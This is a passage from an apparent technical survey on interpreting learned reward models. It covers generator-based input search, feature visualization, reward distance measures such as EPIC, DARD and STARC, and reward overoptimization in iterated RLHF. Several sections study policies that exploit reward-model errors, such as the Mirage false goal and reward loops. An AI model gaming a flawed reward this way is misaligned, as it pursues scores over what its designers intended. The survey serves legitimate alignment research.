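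No published study seems to have trained a GAN on recorded play and then searched it for inputs to interpret a reward model. The closest candidate is Filan's project, whose code is public at HumanCompatibleAI/reward-function-interpretability, but the results in the dissertation come from optimizing pixels and Fourier components. The evidence for latent search as an interpretability tool comes from work on policies, value functions and classifiers, and its usefulness for reward models is inferred from that work.

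Jenner and Gleave cite an earlier conclusion that interpreting rewards may require significantly different methods from interpreting policies. One likely difference is that a value function usually rises gradually as the agent approaches a goal, giving a search a slope to follow, whereas a sparse reward jumps at the last step.

### Latent search on image classifiers

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used latent search in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) to find images that strongly activate chosen units of image classifiers. Their generator was a network that two of them had already trained to reverse a classifier. It took a code, the activations that a photograph produced in one layer of the classifier, and reconstructed the photograph from it. The network was trained to make reconstructions that matched the original's pixels, produced similar features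 in another network, and fooled a discriminator, as in a GAN.

This training did not force the codes to follow any simple distribution, so there was no natural way to sample random images and sort them, and nothing defined a typical code. Instead, Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly each unit of the code responded to real images and clipped that unit to a range from 0 to three standard deviations. They also added a small penalty on the length of the code. The clipping substantially improved the images, but it limits each unit separately, so it still allows very unlikely combinations.

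The results were far more recognizable than those of earlier methods, but they depended heavily on which layer the codes came from. Codes from the convolutional layers, where each number describes a small part of the image, produced repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer, where each number depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest that a search over local codes has to adjust each region without information about the overall scene, such as whether it contains one robin or four. A generator for game frames might have the same problem if it uses local codes.

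The generator was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs mostly of objects, but it also worked well on a classifier of places with nearly the same architecture as the network it had learned to reverse. Image quality fell as the classifier's architecture became less like that network's. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly. A search for the closest training images, both in pixels and in the classifier's internal features, found no sign that the generator was copying training photographs.

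The researchers chose the search settings by looking for the best images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the search found what the unit responds to most.

They illustrate the benefit of the method with a lawn mower. If photographs of lawn mowers on grass activate a unit, the grass may be irrelevant. If an image optimized from scratch for that unit also contains grass, they argue, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, and it may draw grass around lawn mowers whether or not grass activates the unit. With a reward model, one can at least check by editing out the grass and scoring the image again.

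Nguyen and colleagues wanted to replace the clipping with a learned description of which codes are likely. An overlapping team pursued this idea in 2017 with plug and play generative networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as a search that follows the gradient of the objective together with the gradient of the probability, which a learned prior supplies. In the notation used here, each step moves $z$ along a mixture of $\nabla_z \log p(z)$ and $\nabla_z R(G(z))$. For a standard normal $z$, the first term is $-z$, which pulls the search back towards the origin. If each step also adds a suitable amount of noise, the search becomes the random walk described above.

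### Atari and driving agents

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal applied latent search to reinforcement learning in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first tried direct optimization with blurring, random shifts, rotations, scaling, cropping and penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels, but none of these gave realistic game frames.

The generator is a modified variational autoencoder, not a GAN. It was trained on 10,000 frames recorded while the agent under study played, taking a random action 10% of the time. The encoder has four convolutional stages and maps each frame to a normal distribution over 100 latent dimensions, and the decoder mirrors it. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

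An ordinary variational autoencoder loses small details. In Pong, the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, yet the game makes no sense without it. To keep these details, Rupprecht and colleagues weighted the reconstruction error by a saliency map of the agent, so that errors near the ball or an enemy count more. They also added a term that penalizes any difference between the agent's outputs for the original frame and for its reconstruction.

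To test the generator, they let the agent play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones and averaged its scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent played from | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| With saliency weighting | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| With both changes | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong and Atlantis, the full generator preserved everything the agent needed. In Q*bert, the agent lost half its score, so some important detail was missing. A reward model could be tested the same way, by comparing its scores on recorded transitions with its scores on their reconstructions. However, the second change rewards the generator for any pattern that produces the right output, including one too faint for a person to notice, so a good result after that change does not prove that the visible content is right.

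The agents in most of the Atari experiments estimate a value for every action, meaning the discounted reward they expect to collect after taking it. The study defines seven targets for the search in terms of these values, $q_1, \dots, q_m$. The main building block is a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

For values of 1, 2 and 5 and $\beta = 1$, the smooth maximum is about 4.8, and a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to 5. Lowering it leads to states where even the best action has poor prospects. A second target is to raise a smooth minimum, which leads to states where even the worst action is good. A third is to widen the gap between best and worst, to find states where the choice of action matters. Three more use the sum of the values in the same ways, and the last is to raise the value of one chosen action, such as braking.

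The search adjusts the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of a normal distribution in latent space, with a penalty for departing from the standard normal. When $\sigma = 1$, the penalty equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. In the linear example, a penalty weight of $\alpha$ gives a mean of $u/\alpha$ and leaves the spread at 1, so a weight of one third reproduces the last row of the typicality table. Optimizing a distribution this way avoids both the bland vector and the extreme one, as long as the weight is not too small.

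#### What the searches found

The team applied the method to about 50 Atari games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The researchers generated frames that maximized the value of each action in turn. For every action, many of the frames showed the oxygen nearly gone, although going up is the only sensible move then. They suspected that the agent had not learned why it should surface. When they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death, ahead of collisions with enemies. They acknowledge that someone could have spotted this by going through the 10,000 training frames, but reviewing a handful of generated ones was much easier.

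The researchers built their own simulator for the driving experiments. In one experiment, they trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming, then generated states in which the agent expected a low return. The samples showed traffic lights, intersections and other cars, but never a person about to be hit. The researchers inferred that the agent did not expect a large penalty for hitting people. When they moved it to a version of the simulator in which distracted pedestrians stepped into the road, it ran them over.

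The prediction was correct, but the generated images were weak evidence for it. Collisions must have been rare in the generator's training data, so it may have been unable to produce one regardless of the agent's values. The test drive, rather than the images, established the fault. In another experiment, states that maximized braking included empty roads, which showed that the agent sometimes braked for no reason. That finding is less open to the same doubt because it rests on images the generator did produce.

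Rupprecht and colleagues also checked whether the driving samples were new by comparing each one with the closest training frame and counting the pixels that differed by at least 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed, and in 73% of the samples more than a fifth did. The generator was therefore not just copying its training data. However, this test measures only novelty, since a garbled frame would also differ from everything in the training set.

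### Searching for whole sequences

A single frame cannot show how an agent behaves over time. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk that Lee Sharkey gave, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues proposed a generator of whole sequences. They point out that an agent can use its surroundings as a kind of memory. For example, its position in a level may determine what it does next. A generator that imitates the game provides derivatives, which ordinary game software does not, so a gradient can pass through it from a later observation to an earlier action.

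Chiswick and colleagues searched over this generator's latent vector for sequences with high or low value, and for sequences in which value rose or fell from the first half to the second. A sudden fall may reveal a failure that the agent did not predict. They also searched for sequences in which the agent took a specified series of actions or strongly activated a chosen internal unit.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article on what appears to be the same project, describes such a generator for CoinRun. It is a variational autoencoder whose decoder contains the agent itself, with its weights frozen, so the decoder learns only how the game responds. When the researchers replaced the agent with an untrained one, or with a fixed rule that always jumps right, the simulated game still behaved roughly as it should, so the generator had not simply memorized how one agent plays.

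The simulation had faults even after the researchers simplified the game by making the backgrounds black. Sometimes play continued after the agent had reached the coin, even though reaching it ends the level in the real game. This is a problem for a study of reward because touching the coin is the only event that has a reward. The researchers also think a simulator of that size probably could not handle CaveFlyer, another Procgen game, although they expect more modern architectures to do better.

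A generator that produces sequences of frames and actions would suit a reward model that takes transitions as input, because any two consecutive frames and the action between them form a valid input. It would also allow a search for sequences with a high total reward. A search over single transitions may return steps that look valuable only because of reward shaping. Over a long sequence, the shaping terms cancel except at the first and last states, so whatever raises the total is more likely to affect which policies are optimal.

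### Constraining realism without a GAN

Fel and colleagues object to all of these methods because nobody can separate the generator's contribution to an image from that of the network under study, a problem *Feature Visualization* had also pointed out. But Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the overall structure of their images came from the classifier. The disagreement has led to methods that constrain the image with simpler statistics.

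#### Fixing the frequencies

MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues, optimizes an image through its Fourier components. Each component is a wave with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Psychophysical experiments suggest that people recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases, with random crops and a little added noise at each step. The optimizer can't put extra energy into fine texture because the total energy at every frequency is fixed.

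Other networks recognized MACO's images much more often than images from the older Fourier method. With images made for one large classifier, six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of the older method's. In a separate study, 174 people guessed which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, some after seeing images optimized for that unit. Those who had seen MACO's images did better than those who had seen the older method's images, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

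Removing the random crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to about 12 but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues accept that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to expose a network's reliance on an irrelevant cue. They left methods with learned generators out of their benchmark because these would automatically score best on realism, so the study doesn't show which approach reveals more.

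MACO would constrain game transitions only loosely. Fixing the Fourier magnitudes of two 64-by-64 colour frames still leaves about 12,000 free numbers, compared with 100 in a typical latent vector. Random phases with natural magnitudes produce cloudy blotches rather than platforms and coins, and MACO doesn't require the second frame to follow from the first.

#### Matching features of real images

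*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations inside the network match the distribution of activations from a set of reference images, rather than maximizing an activation. The references can be, for example, random photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a unit.

To compare the distributions, the method takes one channel of a layer, sorts its activations over all positions in the image, does the same for the references, and penalizes the squared differences. Suppose a channel has four positions and its activations in a real image are 0, 0, 0 and 9. An optimized image that repeats the same pattern everywhere might have activations of 9, 9, 9 and 9, which would incur a large penalty. If the CoinRun networks reached their huge scores partly through coin-like patches repeated across the frame, as their architecture suggests, this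 method would directly penalize that repetition.

VITAL's images were much easier to recognize than MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, identified the class of 67% of the images VITAL made for one standard classifier, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images as better matches for a class name or a set of reference images, and their own descriptions of them were closer to the correct class. VITAL also did best in a second study, which used the same kind of test as Fel and colleagues.

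This success is partly due to the design, since an image that imitates the features of real dogs should look like a dog. The method is also narrower than latent search. Applied to a reward model, it would need a reference set of transitions, such as the highest-scoring ones, and would summarize what the network extracts from them. It could not find an unfamiliar kind of transition that also scores highly.

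#### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model can impose a stronger constraint without a GAN. At each denoising step, guidance pushes the image slightly along the gradient of the reward. Ideally, this samples images with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta R(x)}$, which is the same tradeoff between typicality and reward as before, but in image space. In practice, the sampling is approximate, partly because the reward model has to score partly denoised images unlike anything in its training data. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion models promising for photographic realism, but warn that they may add artifacts and make the image less faithful to the network under study.

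Latent search can also be applied to a diffusion model's initial noise, leaving the generation process unchanged. The typicality problem is more severe in this case because the initial noise often has as many numbers as the image itself. With $n$ latent dimensions, the best vector of ordinary length lies $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. For a CoinRun transition with 24,576 values, a linear reward could therefore rise by about 157 standard deviations while the noise vector's length stayed normal.

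## Which distribution the inputs should represent

Random samples from even a perfect generator represent only the play of the recorded policies. A finding such as "the reward model is right on 99% of these transitions" holds for that play and may not hold for any other play. A set of inputs is representative if conclusions drawn from it also hold for a stated population, so the researcher has to state the population before choosing the inputs. The coverage distribution is the probability distribution over inputs that the researcher then samples from.

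Researchers often make this choice without much discussion. Jenner and Gleave displayed the reward of every possible transition in their gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid of squares. Their other environment, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward along an expert driver's path. They used the same transitions to choose the shaping term that made each reward easiest to read, so the coverage distribution affected the simplified reward itself as well as which transitions were displayed.

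### Five candidates

The easiest inputs to obtain are the reward model's training data. Low error on a held-out part of this data shows that the network fits its labels on similar inputs, but not how it does so. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on expert play in a gridworld where a goal block appears in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 point for covering it. The model closely matched the true reward on such play. However, when they deleted the goal block from the image, the model gave a reward near 1, and when they put a goal in both corners, it gave about 0 to an agent that reached one of them. It had learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible, because in the training data the agent hides the only block when it succeeds. Policies trained on this reward still did well, even with two goals. But if the world contained an object that destroyed all the goal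 blocks, the reward would lead the agent straight to it.

Rollouts (recorded episodes) of the current policy show what it is learning from now, and so whether the next round of training will push it in a sensible direction. They give little information about how a different policy would turn out if trained on the same reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together, on a task where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The policies trained alongside the two learned rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards got −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues infer that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions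 the original policies made but wrong on those the new policies made.

A third option is to cover every reachable state, meaning any state that some sequence of actions leads to. If a reward model is right on every transition between these states, it is right about every policy in that environment. But a large environment has too many reachable states to list, and drawing pixels at random does not produce them. Averaging the error over all transitions can also hide a serious fault. Suppose an environment has a million possible transitions, and the reward model wrongly gives 10 points to each of ten transitions that form a loop. The average error is 0.0001 points, but an agent that keeps going round the loop collects 10 points at every step.

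That loop shows up in the states that a policy optimized on this reward would visit. Examining those states can establish whether the policy deserves the reward it collects. They are much less useful for finding rewards that are too low, since the policy avoids states with low reward. Filan's CoinRun network gave almost no reward for reaching a coin above the agent. In a version of the game with such coins, a policy trained on that network would have little reason to jump for them, so its rollouts would rarely show the fault.

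Most people ultimately care about deployment, and a sample of real deployment inputs would support conclusions about it. But that sample does not exist before deployment, and conditions can change afterwards. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A and nothing looks wrong. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Even years of deployment records would contain no visits to B or C if A had always been available.

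### The circularity

Several of these failures have a common cause, which can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. An error in a reward model does harm through the policy trained on it, so the scores that matter are those of the transitions that this policy makes or passes up.
2. Which transitions those are depends on the reward model, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including whatever scores highly by mistake.
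3. Someone who fixes the coverage distribution beforehand does not yet know the mistakes, since finding them is the purpose of the exercise.

So no distribution fixed beforehand is sure to give enough weight to the transitions that matter. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) briefly makes this argument against evaluating rewards on a test set. The test can show that a reward is accurate only on the test set's distribution, and optimizing the reward changes the distribution.

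The first premise needs the words "or passes up". Without them, it would imply that the optimized policy's own rollouts are enough, and using only those would miss rewards that are too low. The second premise is a matter of degree, because a policy that trains only briefly from the recorded behaviour stays close to it. The third is slightly too strong, because people can often guess the kind of mistake to expect, such as a reward for the dashboard light instead of the braking, and include inputs that would reveal it.

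The conclusion also has an exception for small environments with a finite number of transitions, where a uniform distribution covers every transition regardless of the reward model's outputs. There are theorems about how accurate the reward has to be on average in this setting before its rare errors stop mattering.

### How coverage enters the EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance between two reward functions that does not require training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first rewrites each reward in a standard form that removes shaping:

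$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are independent random draws from a distribution over states, and $A$ is a random draw from a distribution over actions. If $R$ contains the shaping term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ contributes $+\Phi(s)$ and the average of $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ contributes $-\gamma\,\Phi(s')$, which cancel both parts of the shaping term. EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards on them. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for rewards that agree perfectly to 1 for exact opposites.

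A small distance implies that little is lost by optimizing the wrong reward. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the regret (the return lost, under $R_A$, by following the best policy for $R_B$) is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true rewards. $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, the best policy for $R_A$ and the best policy for $R_B$ each make any given transition with at most $K$ times its probability under $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives a transition a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one of these policies is certain to make it at some step, $K$ is at least 10,000. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives the transition zero probability, no $K$ is large enough and the bound does not apply. This is the same circularity, since one of the two policies is the one optimized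 on the learned reward.

Very broad coverage keeps $K$ finite but makes it large. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so $K$ can be as high as 40,000 under a uniform distribution over all of them. An agent that moves one square at a time can make only about 400 of these transitions, and a uniform distribution over those alone lowers the limit to about 400. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

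They also built a reward, called Mirage, to break the method. It matches the true reward in the maze task except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table lists its EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, alongside the distances for two rewards that networks learned from data.

| Reward | Random play | Expert play | Mixture of the two | Return of a policy trained on it |
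|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward on both random play and expert play, yet it produces a terrible policy. Random play seldom gets past the wall, and the expert goes directly to the goal. A mixture of the two gets past the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the false goal often enough to reveal Mirage's flaw. Mixing worked here because each source covered what the other missed. All three distributions could still miss a false goal that takes skill to reach and that no expert has a reason to approach.

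Gleave and colleagues suggest that if several reward models are close together under EPIC, a researcher could interpret one of them and apply the conclusions to the rest with some guarantee. That guarantee depends on the same $K$.

### Low error on the data, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a learned reward's low average error on a data distribution guarantees low regret. They measure the error as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's range, and the regret as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst possible policies. Their basic setting is an environment with finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends on the state and action.

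If the data distribution gives every state-action pair a nonzero probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the rarest pair, because an average error of $\epsilon$ allows an error of up to $\epsilon/p$ on a pair with probability $p$.

The negative result starts from a fixed error $\epsilon$ and a bad policy whose states and actions together make up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Raising the true reward to its maximum on exactly those states and actions gives a new reward that is correct everywhere else, so its average error is below $\epsilon$. Under the new reward, the bad policy gets the maximum reward at every step, so no policy does better. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, a reward model can be 99% right in this sense on a test set and still give the highest score to the worst policy whose states and actions make up less than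 1% of the data.

No choice of data avoids this in a large enough environment. If more than $1/\epsilon$ bad policies have no states and actions in common, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one has a share below $\epsilon$. For an error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy.

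These worst-case results prove that a reward with low error and high regret exists, but they don't show how often training produces one. A network's errors would have to fall where a policy could exploit them, which would be harder if they varied irregularly from one transition to the next. But Mirage is a working example of the construction, and the rewards that Filan's networks gave to static show that real networks can be very wrong where they had no data. For an interpreter, the result mainly means that finding no errors in a random sample doesn't rule out high regret.

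The size of the problem depends on how far the target policy moves from the data. If no transition is more than $K$ times as common under the policy as in the data, the average error under the policy is at most $K$ times the average error in the data. A bad policy whose transitions make up less than 1% of the data has a $K$ above 100, so the two results agree. A theorem in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a related quantity, the coverage coefficient, in a bound for learning from a fixed set of $n$ comparisons. This coefficient is the squared average error on the target policies' responses divided by the average squared error on the data, for the worst-case candidate model. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to $n$, so offsetting a coefficient 100 times larger takes 100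 times as many comparisons.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's standard form draws $s$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates the reward model on transitions between unrelated states. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on such inputs. For example, no training data shows a home robot teleporting across a room, so the learned reward for that transition is arbitrary, but it still affects EPIC's comparison.

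Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of how the environment works:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The last term still pairs $S'$ with an $S''$ that may not be able to follow $S'$, but the two are close together.

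Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures on two tasks, one where an agent avoids bouncing balls on its way to a goal and one where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. The distances below are measured from the true reward, with random actions as the coverage distribution.

| Task and reward model | EPIC | DARD | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, learned from reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
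| Balls, same but trained on random pairs of states | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Balls, learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm, learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm, same but trained on random pairs of states | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Arm, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm. The EPIC distance between the first model and the true reward was large, although the model produced a good policy. Training the same kind of model on randomly paired states removed nearly all of that distance, which is good evidence that the impossible transitions caused it. For the arm, the preference model was even closer to the true reward under EPIC than the model trained on labels, although the preference model's policy did much worse.

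Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions. A transition that cannot happen in training may become possible in another environment, and a reward that is right only under the current rules may not transfer. Wulfe and colleagues accept this risk, since DARD assumes that the environment will work much the same way in deployment. The better measure therefore depends on which transitions the conclusions are supposed to cover. DARD's choice seems right for a robot that will never teleport, but less so for a walled-off area, because someone may later remove the wall. DARD also works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model dominates the comparison.

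Skalse and colleagues criticize both measures. EPIC's bound scales with the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in total reward. A small EPIC distance can therefore still allow a loss of most of that difference. For DARD, they describe a three-state world where every action leads to the next state in a fixed cycle. Two reward functions that agree on all possible transitions and differ only on impossible ones can still have a DARD distance above zero, even though the choice of action doesn't matter.

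Their own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), averages the impossible transitions away. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, computes the value $V^\pi$ that it expects from each state under the reward in question, and uses

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $\tau$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The result does not depend on $s'$, so only next states that can really occur have any influence. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards bounds the worst-case regret from above and from below, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The upper bound holds for any change of policy that the learned reward approves of, while EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret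 was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

The proofs assume a finite environment in which every state is reachable, and the exact calculation covers every state and action, so there is no need to choose a coverage distribution. In a large environment, the distance has to be estimated from a sample, which requires choosing one. Sampling can also distort the result. In a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, though the estimates ranked the rewards in the right order.

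Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that computing value functions takes much of the work these measures were supposed to avoid. They also show that EPIC deteriorates quickly when data is missing. In a world of eight states, they applied a different random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times and computed the standardized reward of one transition each time. The result should always be the same, and it was when the sample included every transition. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about 33% of transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. Their own measure is steadier because it adds terms that rely mostly on transitions the sample is likely to contain, but it cannot supply the rewards of unrecorded transitions.

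### Ways around the circularity

The direct way to get the missing distribution is to train a policy on the reward model and look at what it produces. This takes a lot of compute and shows only the result of one training run. Another run, or a better algorithm, may expose a different fault in the reward model.

Mixing distributions takes fewer resources. In an equal mixture of four sources, every transition is at least a quarter as probable as it is in any one source. This limits how much the mixture can underweight the policies in it and others that behave like them. A sensible mixture for CoinRun might contain random play, expert play, rollouts of several half-trained policies, and rollouts of a policy trained on an earlier version of the reward. The last source at least contains the results of optimizing against a similar network.

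Iteration goes further by retraining the reward model on the latest policy's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* did this continuously, and credits the fresh comparisons with preventing the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iteration more systematically on small language models, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the larger reward model chose one response from each pair, and a new small reward model was trained on those choices.

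Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round. For most variants, the gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the data so far worked much better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. This fits the circularity argument, since a model trained only on the newest responses may lose what it learned from older ones and become vulnerable to an old exploit again.

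Iteration leaves anyone interpreting the final reward model with data that is one round behind. The data comes from policies trained on earlier reward models, and the policy that will optimize the final one does not exist yet. The mismatch is probably small if successive policies have stopped changing much, but checking this requires training one more policy.

Another approach is to keep the policy near the data, usually with a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a reference policy. This weakens the second premise of the argument. But the usual penalty limits the average departure, so the policy can still make a few rare transitions much more often than the reference does.

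Latent search follows the third premise, because the reward model influences which inputs are chosen. A researcher can train a generator on a broad mixture and then sample it with probability proportional to $p(z)\,e^{\beta R(G(z))}$, which favours inputs that this reward model overrates. When each input is a complete decision, such as a single response to a prompt, this approximates what the optimized policy would do. A policy trained to maximize the reward minus the standard penalty ideally converges to the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is the same formula. The approximation is much weaker in a game, since a highly rewarded transition may be hard to reach, or the steps leading to it may lose more reward than it gives.

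### How many draws it takes

A sample from the right distribution can still miss the cases of interest. If a generator reproduces the 0.93% share of rewarded transitions in Filan's CoinRun recordings, the chance that 100 random samples contain none of them is

$$(1 - 0.0093)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

If each sample has a 0.93% chance of containing a coin, a 95% chance of getting at least one coin takes 321 samples, because $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9907$ is about 320.6. One coin is little evidence, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 1,700 samples.

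If $n$ random samples contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the error rate in the distribution they came from is below about $3/n$. Someone who checks 300 random transitions and finds no errors can conclude, with that confidence, that the reward model is wrong on fewer than about 1% of transitions in that distribution. In CoinRun, a reward model with an error rate that low could still be wrong about every coin.

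Reweighting means drawing the rare cases more often than they occur. One way is to discard most of the unrewarded transitions before training the generator, as Filan did with about 95% of them for Heist. Another is to draw a fixed number from each group. To recover an average for the original population, each sample then counts with a weight $w$, its probability in the population divided by its probability in the new scheme. The cost is a less precise average. If the quantity varies about equally in both groups, $n$ weighted samples are worth

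$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

ordinary ones. For 100 CoinRun samples, this gives:

| How the samples are drawn | Rewarded transitions, on average | Chance of none | Worth in ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they occur | 0.93 | 39% | 100 |
| After discarding 95% of the unrewarded | 16 | 1 in 30 million | 86 |
| 50 from each group | 50 | 0 | 51 |

It is reasonable to lose half the precision on ordinary transitions to get 50 coins instead of one. Knowing which transitions belong in which group is a more serious difficulty. In a game, the true reward determines the group. Where no true reward is available, the obvious substitute is the reward model's own score, but this puts every coin that the model misses in the wrong group. Suppose the model gives 5% of coins a score near 0. Those coins make up about one in 2,100 of the low-scoring transitions, so 50 samples from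 that group have only about a 2% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% requires about 6,400 samples. Grouping by predicted reward therefore works well for finding scores that are too high but poorly for finding ones that are too low.

Weights can also adapt recorded play to a different policy, but estimates quickly lose precision as that policy diverges from the recorded play. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded transitions are of a kind that makes up 40% of an optimized policy's behaviour. A sample of 1,000 recorded transitions contains about one of that kind, with a weight of 400, while the other 999 have weights of about 0.6. By the formula above, the sample gives about as much precision as six transitions drawn from the optimized policy. If the recordings contain no transitions of that kind, weighting can't add them.

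## Which inputs to show from that distribution

A person can study only a few dozen inputs from a coverage distribution, so researchers must choose a selection rule as well as a distribution. If two researchers sample the same generator, but one looks at random draws and the other looks only at the highest-scoring ones, they can get very different impressions of the same reward model.

Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 CoinRun transitions, about 93 of which show the agent reaching the coin, and has time to look at 20.

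| Rule | What the 20 inputs would probably be | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Ordinary play, with an 83% chance of no coin at all | Rare events |
| Highest reward | Near-identical pictures of the agent touching a coin, or inputs the model overrates | Coins that the model fails to reward |
| Lowest reward | Unrewarded transitions that the model happens to score slightly below 0 | Most of what the model has learned about coins |
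| Greatest uncertainty | Borderline cases, such as an agent one step from the coin | Mistakes the model is sure about |
| Greatest novelty | Unusual scenery and garbled frames | Typical behaviour |
| Pairs that differ in one respect | The same scene with and without the coin | Features nobody thought to vary |

Random draws directly estimate how often the reward model is wrong. The other selection rules need reweighting to estimate this, but they find particular kinds of input much faster.

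### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) tested four of these rules in ReQueST, a system that trains a reward model rather than explaining one. ReQueST generates trajectories (sequences of states and actions), has a user label each transition, and retrains the reward model on the labels. Because the trajectories are imaginary, the user can label a crash without a real crash happening.

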